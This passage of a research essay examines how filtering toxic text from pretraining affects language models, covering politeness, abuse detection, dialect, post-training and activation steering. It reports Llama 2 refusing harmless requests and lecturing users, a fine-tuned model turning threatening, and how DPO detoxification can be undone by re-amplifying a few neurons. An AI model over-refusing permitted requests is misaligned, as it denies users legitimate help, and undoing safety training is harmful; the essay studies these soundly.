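Filtering experiments mostly count how often something bad appears, but politeness also depends on the listener and the situation. "Open your mouth" is normal from a dentist but rude from a stranger on a train. Welbl and colleagues similarly note that toxicity ratings vary with the rater's culture and the context the rater imagines, and that sarcasm is a common cause of disagreement.

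A sentence can be contemptuous without profanity, like the earlier one about a dishonest religion, or coarse but kind, like "Oh shit, you poor thing, come in and sit down." A reply can also be impolite because of what it leaves out. Suppose a user writes that her mother has died and asks how to cancel the phone contract. A reply with four correct instructions and no sympathy would get a toxicity score near 0. Deleting abuse from the training text won't teach a model to offer condolences unless the remaining text contains enough examples of people offering them.

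Filtering can remove the examples most useful for training a polite model. A corpus might contain 1,000 exchanges between strangers, with both people civil in 900 of them. The other 100 open rudely, and 60 of those get a rude answer and 40 a calm one.

| What the developer removes | Exchanges left | Rude answers left | Examples of answering a rude opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 60 | 60 rude, 40 calm |
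| Every exchange containing rudeness | 900 | 0 | none |
| Only exchanges with a rude answer | 940 | 0 | 40 calm |

If the developer removes nothing, the best prediction after a rude opening is a rude answer with probability 0.6. If the developer drops all 100 exchanges with rude openings, the corpus contains no rude answers, but it also loses its only 40 examples of a calm answer to a rude opening. The model then has to generalise from other text, and it might carry over the calm tone of the 900 civil exchanges or continue in the tone of the opening, as language models tend to do. The strictest model of Welbl and colleagues fits the second possibility better, since its toxicity probability was 17% after harmless prompts and 41% after toxic ones.

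Removing only the 60 bad exchanges would be better, but most filters do not check who is being rude to whom. The choice of cut-off can help a little. If a rude sentence scores 0.9, a calm one scores 0.1 and the filter averages them, a rude message with a rude answer scores 0.9 and one with a calm answer scores 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 removes the 60 exchanges with rude answers and keeps the 40 with calm ones, while a cut-off of 0.2 removes them all. On a corpus like this one, a stricter filter would therefore leave the model less polite than a lenient one would. Real scores are much noisier, and nobody in these experiments counted how many calm answers the filters removed.

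### What post-training contributes

In post-training, a developer can write the missing examples directly, pairing a hostile opening with a good reply. This was part of Meta's reasoning in 2023, when it chose not to filter toxic text from the pretraining data of its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on them, says that unfiltered data makes the models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and avoids accidentally erasing some groups of people from the data. It also says, without giving figures, that models trained on less heavily filtered text later needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this. Meta counted only about 0.2% of the documents as toxic.

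Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, and the answers the model should give. After collecting a few thousand of these examples, the team switched to reinforcement learning. Annotators compared several answers to each hostile prompt and picked the safest. The team trained a separate model on these choices to supply the rewards. The team also had the model answer some prompts with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" added in front, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

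Post-training reduced the largest Llama 2 model's rate of toxic output from 24.60% to 0.01% on ToxiGen, a test that uses statements about minority groups. Falcon 7B's rate fell only from 14.53% to 7.89%, and MPT 7B's from 22.32% to 16.33%, when their developers tuned them to follow instructions. The size of the effect presumably depends on how much of the post-training deals with hostile or hateful prompts.

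The Llama 2 assistant also shows that a model can avoid abusive language and still be tiresome. It sometimes refused harmless requests because they contained one alarming word, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". When someone asked for a silly guide arguing that the Moon landing was faked, one version replied with a lecture on misinformation. Such refusals get full marks on a toxicity test. They were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on prompts chosen to look dangerous.

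More recent measurements also find a large drop, with a clear limit. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions released by the same companies. These are their toxicity probabilities:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.58% | 62.79% |
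| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.67% | 79.26% |

The toxicity probabilities that Zhang and colleagues report look like the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output. The paper defines them as average scores, but they cannot be, because some are higher than the average maximum score reported for the same model. If they are shares, post-training removed most toxic output after harmless prompts, but more than half of toxic prompts still produced some. Another base model in the study, the multilingual Bloom 7B, scored 10.33% on harmless prompts and 95.57% on toxic ones. Its developers had filtered pornographic spam from its corpus, so it may be another case where cleaner text helps mainly when prompts are harmless. But Bloom also differs from the other models in its mix of languages.

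*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, gives much lower figures for finished assistants. It tested 20 post-trained models on a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, and they scored between 0.0 and 4.2. Both sizes of Apertus, whose developers had filtered toxic pages from much of its pretraining text, scored 0.2. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.4. These numbers cannot be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues because the test uses a different classifier, Llama Guard 3. Differences this small are also weak evidence of the value of filtering, since a test can't show what the pretraining filter contributed if post-training brings nearly every model close to zero.

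Even methods that work on training data may not need to be used from the start of training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training text contributes most to toxic output and suppresses its influence. When the researchers applied this method to existing base models during further training, expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, about as much as when they applied it during pretraining. About 400 million tokens were enough to reduce toxicity substantially, which for the largest model took 0.13% of the computation used in its original training.

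### Assistants that soften text unasked

Toxicity tests mostly ask a model to continue a text. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) instead gave an assistant a task that did not call for a change of tone. They collected 599 coarse, insulting or otherwise sensitive expressions from dictionaries, found 23,347 web sentences containing them, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without mentioning style or offensiveness. The model refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 cases.

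Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 original sentences and one paraphrase of each, without knowing which was which. They sorted the sentences into four levels: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. After paraphrasing, 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% moved to one of the two milder levels. On a scale of 1 to 4, taboo sentences dropped by an average of 1.7.

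Some ratings would differ even if the assistant changed nothing, because raters are inconsistent and a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But random disagreement should move about as many sentences up as down between any two levels. A test of this symmetry gave a p-value below 0.0001, so the softening is very unlikely to be noise.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to post-training. That is plausible, but they tested one assistant and did not compare it with its base model, so a pretraining filter could also have contributed. Softening is also not always helpful. In one example, the assistant replaced a slur for gay men in a greeting with "individual". If a user were paraphrasing a witness statement about harassment, the same change would remove the evidence.

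### When profanity brings other traits with it

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post describing a small experiment, suggests that adding or removing swearing can also change the rest of a model's behaviour. "Emergent misalignment" is the surprising result that training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The experiment tested whether swearing alone would do the same.

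The author had a model write short answers about random Wikipedia topics, then had a second model add frequent swearing without changing the facts or making the answers less helpful. The second model and a third screened the results and rejected any that insulted the reader or added slurs. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining 2,000 or so examples, and trained another copy on the original clean answers as a control.

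The first copy's behaviour changed in ways beyond swearing. When a user said they were bored, it insulted them and then offered to help. When offered a wish, it demanded, in threatening and sexual language, the address of a woman who had left "him". Other answers were selfish, incoherent, or political in a way that commercial assistants avoid. The author thought all these answers fitted the sort of person who swears a lot. On this account, the model had learned during pretraining to associate swearing with a kind of speaker, and the fine-tuning brought out that speaker's other habits too.

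The measurements are weak. A language model graded the answers and marked down harmless ones for swearing, even after the author told it to ignore tone. The author then read the 75 worst-rated answers and found far fewer malicious ones than the grades implied, though the control had produced none. This was one person's work on one small model, and relatives checked ten of the judgements. The author reviewed only 30 of the accepted training examples by hand, so some hostility could have slipped in. The experiment also added profanity to a finished assistant, and removing it from pretraining text need not have the opposite effect. A model pretrained without profanity has fewer examples of kindness in coarse language to learn from.

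## What a model trained on cleaned text fails to understand

A model that has read little coarse language may misread it when a user writes it. The main evidence comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the largest public experiment on data curation at the time. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on differently curated text and measured the models' toxic output and their ability to identify toxic text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) still described studies of the effects of toxicity filters as limited.

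### The experiment

Longpre and colleagues started from two corpora, C4 without its word-list filter and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, code and court opinions. They removed near-duplicates and then changed one thing at a time. They trained some models to test the effect of the text's age or of removing a whole source, and the rest to test filters.

Each toxicity filter removed every document that Perspective scored above a set threshold, which was 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. An inverse filter removed the documents with the lowest scores, below 0.06. The team filtered for quality with the classifier Google had built for its PaLM and GLaM models, which gives better ratings to text resembling Wikipedia and books. They tried four cut-offs, and also an inverse filter that removed the text the classifier rated best.

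The researchers measured toxic generation by each model's toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts. To measure how well the models identified toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. The examples came from Social Bias Frames (implied stereotypes), ToxiGen (subtle statements about minorities) and two rounds of DynaHate (hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers). The score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a random abusive text above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on more than two dozen datasets.

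These are the results for C4. The toxic output columns give the toxicity probability, the identification column gives the average of the four test scores, and the last column gives values relative to the unfiltered model, which is 0.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
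| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 88.3 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 88.1 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 87.3 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter more than halved the rate of toxic output after harmless prompts, and with prompts about gender, race and religion, the toxic share of continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. But average question-answering scores fell by 2.7 points and toxicity identification scores by 4.6. The filtered model ranked about 16% of pairs wrongly, compared with 11% for the unfiltered one. Most of this loss came from DynaHate, which includes abuse that someone had tried to disguise. Scores there dropped by 6.9 and 8.6 points, compared with less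 than 2 on the other two datasets.

All the identification scores come from models that had already been trained on the task, for 10,000 steps of 128 labelled texts each, or 1.28 million examples including repeats. This training was the same for every model, so any systematic difference in the scores has to come from pretraining. In this experiment, training a model to detect abuse after removing abuse from its pretraining text did not close the gap.

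Filtering the Pile had similar but smaller effects. With 60% of the text left, toxic output after harmless prompts fell from 44% to 31%, and the average identification score fell from 88.6 to 86.2.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, because each run was expensive, so some of the differences between their models could be chance. The unfiltered C4 model appears in two of their tables, scoring 91.2 on Social Bias Frames in one and 93.1 in the other, so a gap of two points on a single test means little. Its averages over the four tests are much closer, at 88.9 and 88.8. The average identification score also falls at every step from the loosest cut-off to the strictest, which would be unlikely if filtering had no effect. The differences at 0.95 and 0.9 may be chance, but the drop at 0.3 looks real.

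### Two surprises

Among the toxicity filters, the inverse one gave the best identification scores on all four tests. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to developers who want a model to detect abuse. Removing 8% of the corpus raises the share of everything else, including abuse, by only about a twelfth, so greater exposure to abuse may not fully explain the higher scores.

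Another explanation is that the filter also removed poor text. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores tend to have higher quality scores than documents with low ones. An inverse toxicity filter may therefore be partly a quality filter, which would also explain why question answering improved. The strictest quality filter averaged 90.3 on identification, slightly better than the inverse toxicity filter.

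Quality filtering also raised the rate of toxic generation after harmless prompts, from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%, depending on the cut-off. Books may be part of the reason, since they were the most profane part of the Pile and also scored high for quality. A filter that favours text resembling books may therefore keep more profanity. This fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters remove harmful sentences at a lower rate than other sentences. However, removing the highest-quality text also raised the rate, to 44.3%, which the books explanation cannot account for. Longpre and colleagues say that a single quality score is not enough to explain it.

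### Missing abuse or missing text?

The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of C4. Removing that much text might make a model worse at many tasks, whatever the text was about. Longpre and colleagues concede that the decline in question answering may come from the smaller amount of training data, and the same could be true of the decline in identifying toxic text.

The filtered models probably trained on as much text as the others, even though their corpora were smaller. The paper lists a single training length of 88,064 steps, each covering 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 185 billion tokens in total. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without the word list. The most heavily filtered corpus, at 61% of that size, would have about 120 billion tokens, so the model trained on it would have gone through it roughly one and a half times.

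Repetition on this scale costs very little. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. If a corpus has U unique tokens and the model makes R extra passes over it, the training is worth about as much as a single pass over

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. With U at 120 billion and R at 0.54, D′ is about 184 billion, almost the full 185. In one of their direct comparisons, a model that made four passes over a smaller corpus ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that read four times as much unique text once. These results concern general prediction, though, and a model could match another on that while knowing fewer insults.

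The loss in identification after toxicity filtering is hard to blame only on having less training text. Removing all code and mathematics from the Pile left 80.9% of the text, and average identification rose slightly, from 88.6 to 88.8. Removing documents with a toxicity score above 0.5 left almost the same amount, 80.7%, but identification fell to 87.2. The strictest quality filter on C4 discarded 54% of the text, and identification still improved. Neither comparison is ideal, since a model can learn little about insults from code, and a quality filter is meant to discard text of little use.

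*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports an experiment that added toxic text instead of removing it. The researchers kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive discussions, until these made up as much as a quarter of the corpus. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan posts were better at detecting toxic text on ToxiGen, although they were also trained on more text in total.

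A random-removal control would mostly settle whether the filtered model scored lower on identification because it had less text or because of what the filter removed. A developer would remove a random 39% of C4, train for the same number of steps, and repeat both this run and the filtered run with several random seeds. A similar loss of about 4.6 points would mean the cause was the amount of text removed, while a score near 88.9 would mean it was the content. The randomly removed documents should also match the filtered ones in length, because documents with high toxicity scores in C4 were 2.5 times longer than average. Length might matter even more for question answering, where losing long, well-written pages could hurt a model even if the abuse in them was no use to it.

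### Slang and dialect

Identification tests measure only whether a model can recognise abusive text. A model also has to understand what informal sentences mean, and the evidence that filtering harms this ability is less direct.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make an already trained GPT-2 model less toxic. These were training it further on harmless comments, steering its word choices with a classifier, steering them with a second language model, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 40 tokens.

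Steering with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The test for African American English used tweets paired with White-aligned versions of the same content. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American versions as on the White-aligned ones. Steering it with the second language model at full strength raised that ratio to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with stronger detoxification for every method measured this way.

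Crowdworkers then compared the treated models' continuations with the original model's, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. The treated models were less toxic, but they changed the subject more often, especially after prompts in African American English. In one pair of prompts, the writer describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The model steered by a classifier continued the White-aligned version with the writer trying to get the man to leave her alone, but it continued the African American version with text about heaven and Michigan.

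Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators who do not know African American English tend to mark it as toxic, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter that relies on such a classifier would make the same mistakes.

Word lists also change which parts of a dialect survive. *Data Caricatures* reports that all the grammatical features of African American English it tracked became rarer after C4's list was applied. Leaving out a form of "be", as in "he running", had been the most common feature and became much less common. Models may also learn the dialect poorly from the text that remains. Native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% of the C4 pages that the automatic classifier had labelled as African American English with at least 90% confidence. Many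 of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Two recent studies tested language models on slang, but neither tested sarcasm or compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, used film subtitles to build tests such as finding slang in a sentence and identifying its region or period. GPT-4 did well without being given examples. *Far Out* (2026) tested slang from India and Australia. Average accuracy reached 0.8 when models chose from a list of answers, but they were worse at producing the right expression themselves. Rare slang is hard to learn from any corpus, so these weaknesses may have nothing to do with filtering.

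The direct evidence on models pretrained on filtered text is that they are worse at identifying abuse, as Longpre and colleagues found, and at predicting African American English, as Welbl and colleagues found. It is reasonable to infer from the work on GPT-2 that such models would also misunderstand slang or fail to follow a conversation, but nobody in these studies tested this.

### An upset user and a joke between friends

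A model whose training data contains swearing mostly in labelled examples of abuse could easily misread a request for help as hostile. Suppose someone writes to a housing charity's chat assistant: "Three fucking hours on hold and I'm sleeping in my car tonight. I can't do this shit any more." The message doesn't insult or threaten anyone. The user needs somewhere to sleep, and the last sentence may be a sign of a more serious crisis.

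Instructions can help here. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) includes a prompt for classifying harmful text, with separate labels for profanity, hostility and threats. The threat label is only for text that expresses or advocates harm or serious retaliation, and the model is told not to infer a threat from anger. A model that followed the prompt would label the housing message only as obscene. The prompt has no label for distress, so the model would still need to recognise that without its help.

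An assistant that can end conversations, and that mistakes distress for abuse, might end one when the user most needs an answer. *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)* (2025) describes a test of whether small open models say they are willing to continue talking to a user. Gemma 2 9B agreed in all 40 trials with friendly users and in none of the 40 with abusive ones, while Llama 3.1 8B agreed in 17 of 40 abusive trials. Those users really were abusive, so the results don't show whether the models would mistake distress for abuse. The test also measured only stated preferences, not whether a model would actually end a conversation.

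"You're dead tomorrow, dickhead" is harder for a moderation tool to classify, because it is banter between friends before a football match but a threat from a man to the woman who has just left him. To tell the difference, the tool needs the earlier messages and must also have learned how friends talk.

A filter can distort what a model learns about how a phrase is used. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 conversations containing "you're dead" are jokes and 200 are threats. If 600 of the jokes and 50 of the threats contain swearing, a filter that removes conversations with swearing leaves 200 jokes and 150 threats, so the share of jokes falls from 80% to 57%. The model also sees none of the 650 conversations with swearing, 92% of which were jokes. The shift would go the other way if swearing were more common in threats than in jokes.

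Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, pose a similar problem, and existing tools handle them badly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses. WildGuard, a moderation model, had an accuracy of 37% and almost never recognised a reclaimed use. Perspective also ranked near the bottom, which the researchers take as a sign that generative models benefit from using context. The study did not examine pretraining filters, so we cannot tell from it whether they caused any of these errors.

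### Can a developer put the vocabulary back?

A defender of filtering could answer that a model does not need to learn swearing from the open web. The developer can teach the model these words later from a smaller, well-labelled set, or explain them in the prompt, without training it on a great deal of abuse.

Some evidence supports this. Sun and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on their subtitle data did about as well as GPT-4. The better multiple-choice results in *Far Out* suggest that a model can often recognise a meaning once someone offers it, so a short glossary in the prompt might help a lot. It would be simple to tell a moderation tool that the players in a chat insult each other before every match.

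But the experiment by Longpre and colleagues tests this reply directly, at least for detecting abuse, and the filtered models still did worse than unfiltered ones after fine-tuning. The researchers did not test prompting, but they suspect the results would be similar. *Policy Over Purpose* also found no consistent advantage for moderation models over general-purpose ones, so specialised training does not reliably teach a model to read context. A glossary can cover only the expressions that the developer expects users to write.

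The fine-tuning sets were also mostly about labelling abuse. A developer who wanted to restore ordinary informal language would use broader text, such as conversations in which people swear while joking, grieving or complaining. Researchers could fine-tune filtered and unfiltered models on increasing amounts of this text and see whether their scores converge. Until someone does, the safer choice for a moderation model is to keep abusive text in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues go further and advise developers in general to prioritise identifying toxic text during pretraining, since later methods can reduce toxic output.

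## Why some exposure to abusive text can make it easier to suppress

Training on some abusive text helps a model recognise abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard argue that it can also help a model meant to be polite. They accept that abusive training text makes a base model ruder, but claim that the model also represents abuse more distinctly, so developers can suppress it afterwards with less damage to everything else the model does.

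### Abuse as a direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's activations. In Olmo-1B, the model in the Harvard team's main experiment, the list has 1,024 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 1,024-dimensional space. A feature such as "this text is abusive" has a linear representation if moving the point along one fixed direction strengthens or weakens that feature.

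Researchers find the direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the products. Suppose there are only two activations and the probe's weights are (0.6, 0.8). A text with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 for abuse, and a text with activations (1, −1) scores −0.2. If the probe separates abusive from harmless texts well, (0.6, 0.8) is a good estimate of the abuse direction.

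Models don't represent every feature as a clean direction, and frequency in the training text seems to matter. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and counted how often the two names appeared together during training. In an Olmo model with 7 billion weights, linear representations formed consistently once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion weights, the threshold was about 4,000. The study tested facts rather than tone of voice, but it independently supports part of the Harvard argument.

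### When features get in each other's way

A model usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. The Harvard team defines the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

where each v is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

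If three features lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of 0.5. At 0°, 80° and 100°, the first feature's entanglement is only 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94. Suppose the first feature is abuse and a developer shifts the activations by 2 units along its direction. This also moves each of the other two features by 1 unit in the first layout, but by only about 0.35 in the second.

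The team used a toy model to test whether a feature becomes less entangled when the training data contains more of it. The model had four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, each a rule for repeating the same four symbols in a different order, such as A-B-C-D or A-C-B-D. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The team made one chain rarer than the others, varied how much data that chain supplied, and trained 10 models on each mixture.

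The rare chain's features were more entangled than the others. As the chain's share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards about 0.8, the average for the other features. The toy experiment therefore suggests that when a model sees very little of one kind of data, the features for that data remain badly entangled. It does not show that their entanglement keeps falling once that data is as common as the rest.

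### Adding 4chan to C4

In the main experiment, mentioned earlier, the team added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board to a fixed amount of C4 and trained two Olmo-1B models on each mixture. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), which uses a sample from the same collection, describes the board as notorious for racist, sexist and obscene posts. The share of 4chan text rose to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The team treats C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic, which is only roughly right, since GPT-4o labelled about 2% of C4 pages as toxic in the test by Mendu and colleagues.

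Each of Olmo-1B's 24 layers has 16 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The team trained a probe on each of these 384 heads, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any. This is a small gain, but the 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and the steering method uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 11 toxic ones for the 4chan model and 6 for the other.

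"When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B, so the link to the toy experiment is indirect. A probe can become more accurate without its direction moving away from those of other features.

The 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% with 10% 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. However, guessing would score 25%, so models this small have little ability to lose.

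### How inference-time intervention works

The team then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering them with inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful.

The developer first ranks the attention heads by probe accuracy and selects the best. For each selected head, the developer needs a direction θ, which can be the probe's weights or the line from the average activation for unwanted text to the average for wanted text. At every new token, the method adds a fixed amount of this direction to the head's output. Ignoring the layer's other components, the activations x become

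x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ (aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here aₕ is the normal output of head h, and Qₕ converts it back to the full 1,024 dimensions. σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θₕ, and α is the strength the developer chooses. θₕ is zero for heads that were not selected.

The earlier text at (2, 1), which scored 2.0 for abuse, can serve as an example of a head's output. Reducing abuse means setting θ to the reverse of the abuse direction, (−0.6, −0.8). With σ at 0.25 and α at 4, the shift is 4 × 0.25 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8). The output becomes (1.4, 0.2) and the abuse score falls to 1.0. With α at 12, the output becomes (0.2, −1.4) and the score falls to −1.0. The stronger shift also moves every entangled feature three times as far, which is why steering can damage other aspects of the model's writing.

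### What happened after steering

The Harvard team steered 30 heads at three strengths. The table shows toxicity scores from the Perspective API, from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which measures the damage to general prediction.

| Steering | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RealToxicity-Prompts | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicity-Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
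| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak (α = 4) | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium (α = 8) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong (α = 12) | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it scored lower on ToxiGen than the C4 model did with strong steering, and its loss hardly rose. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. With larger shares, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the C4 model's. The team does not recommend 10% as a general rule and says developers should find the right share by experiment.

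The picture is less favourable at higher strengths. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model, and its perplexity went from about 14 to 25. This is not what we would expect if abuse were simply less entangled in the 4chan model. The same α may produce a bigger shift there, because σ can differ between models, so it is fairer to compare the two at the same loss. Drawing straight lines between the C4 model's results gives the following:

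- At a loss of 2.65, the 4chan model is ahead by about 18 points on ToxiGen and 4 points on RealToxicityPrompts.
- At a loss of 2.85, it is ahead by about 13 points on ToxiGen and less than 1 point on RealToxicityPrompts.

The team trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, so RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent test. The advantage on that test is real at low strengths but almost disappears at higher ones.

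Two methods that do not rely on a probe also worked better on the 4chan model. One was a written instruction to avoid toxic content. It lowered the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 24.8 but left the C4 model's almost unchanged, at 31.0. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. For each pair of answers to a prompt, DPO minimises

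−log s(β [log p(better)/p₀(better) − log p(worse)/p₀(worse)])

where p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training therefore makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. After DPO, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the C4 model scored 29.7, with losses of 2.73 and 2.71. For a developer, this is probably the most relevant result in the paper. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations showed the same pattern but a much smaller gap, 25.8 against 28.0.

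### What preference training leaves in place

The Harvard team got the idea partly from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO does inside GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights. Each layer of the model has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly it fires. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe and searched for neurons whose vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Some of these vectors made swear words more likely, and others favoured insults such as "idiots" and "smug".

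Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme output, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. DPO barely changed the toxic vectors. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers shifted the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons fire, which bypassed the model's ability to produce abuse without removing it. When they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by 10, so that those neurons fired more easily, toxicity went back up to 0.458.

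Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, with up to 8 billion weights. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to the levels they had after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, nearly half of which moved towards toxicity. A few toxic neurons therefore explain only part of the effect, but Yang and colleagues also conclude that preference training only superficially hides the harmful ability.

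The Harvard team reasons that if post-training cannot remove abuse from a model, developers may as well help the model represent it clearly. Others respond to the same problem by trying to remove the abuse. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes rewriting toxic passages in the corpus, which reduced toxicity probability from 42% to 18% in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL had already been trained on plenty of abuse, so the result is weak evidence about a model that never was. *IF-GUIDE* reports that suppressing the influence of toxic tokens during training reduced toxicity by up to three times as much as DPO and similar methods.

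A third option is to erase the representation after pretraining. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method for this and reports that it withstood relearning and adversarial prompts in tests on small models such as GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. But *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning technique to toxicity, and the researchers had to design a method that works on several layers at once.

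The finding by Lee and colleagues is also a reason not to add abusive text, at least for models with public weights. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and have a model that scores 46 on RealToxicityPrompts instead of 31. DPO changes the weights, but they could undo its effect in the way Lee and colleagues showed. The Harvard team did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring the abuse back.

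### Would it work in a large model?

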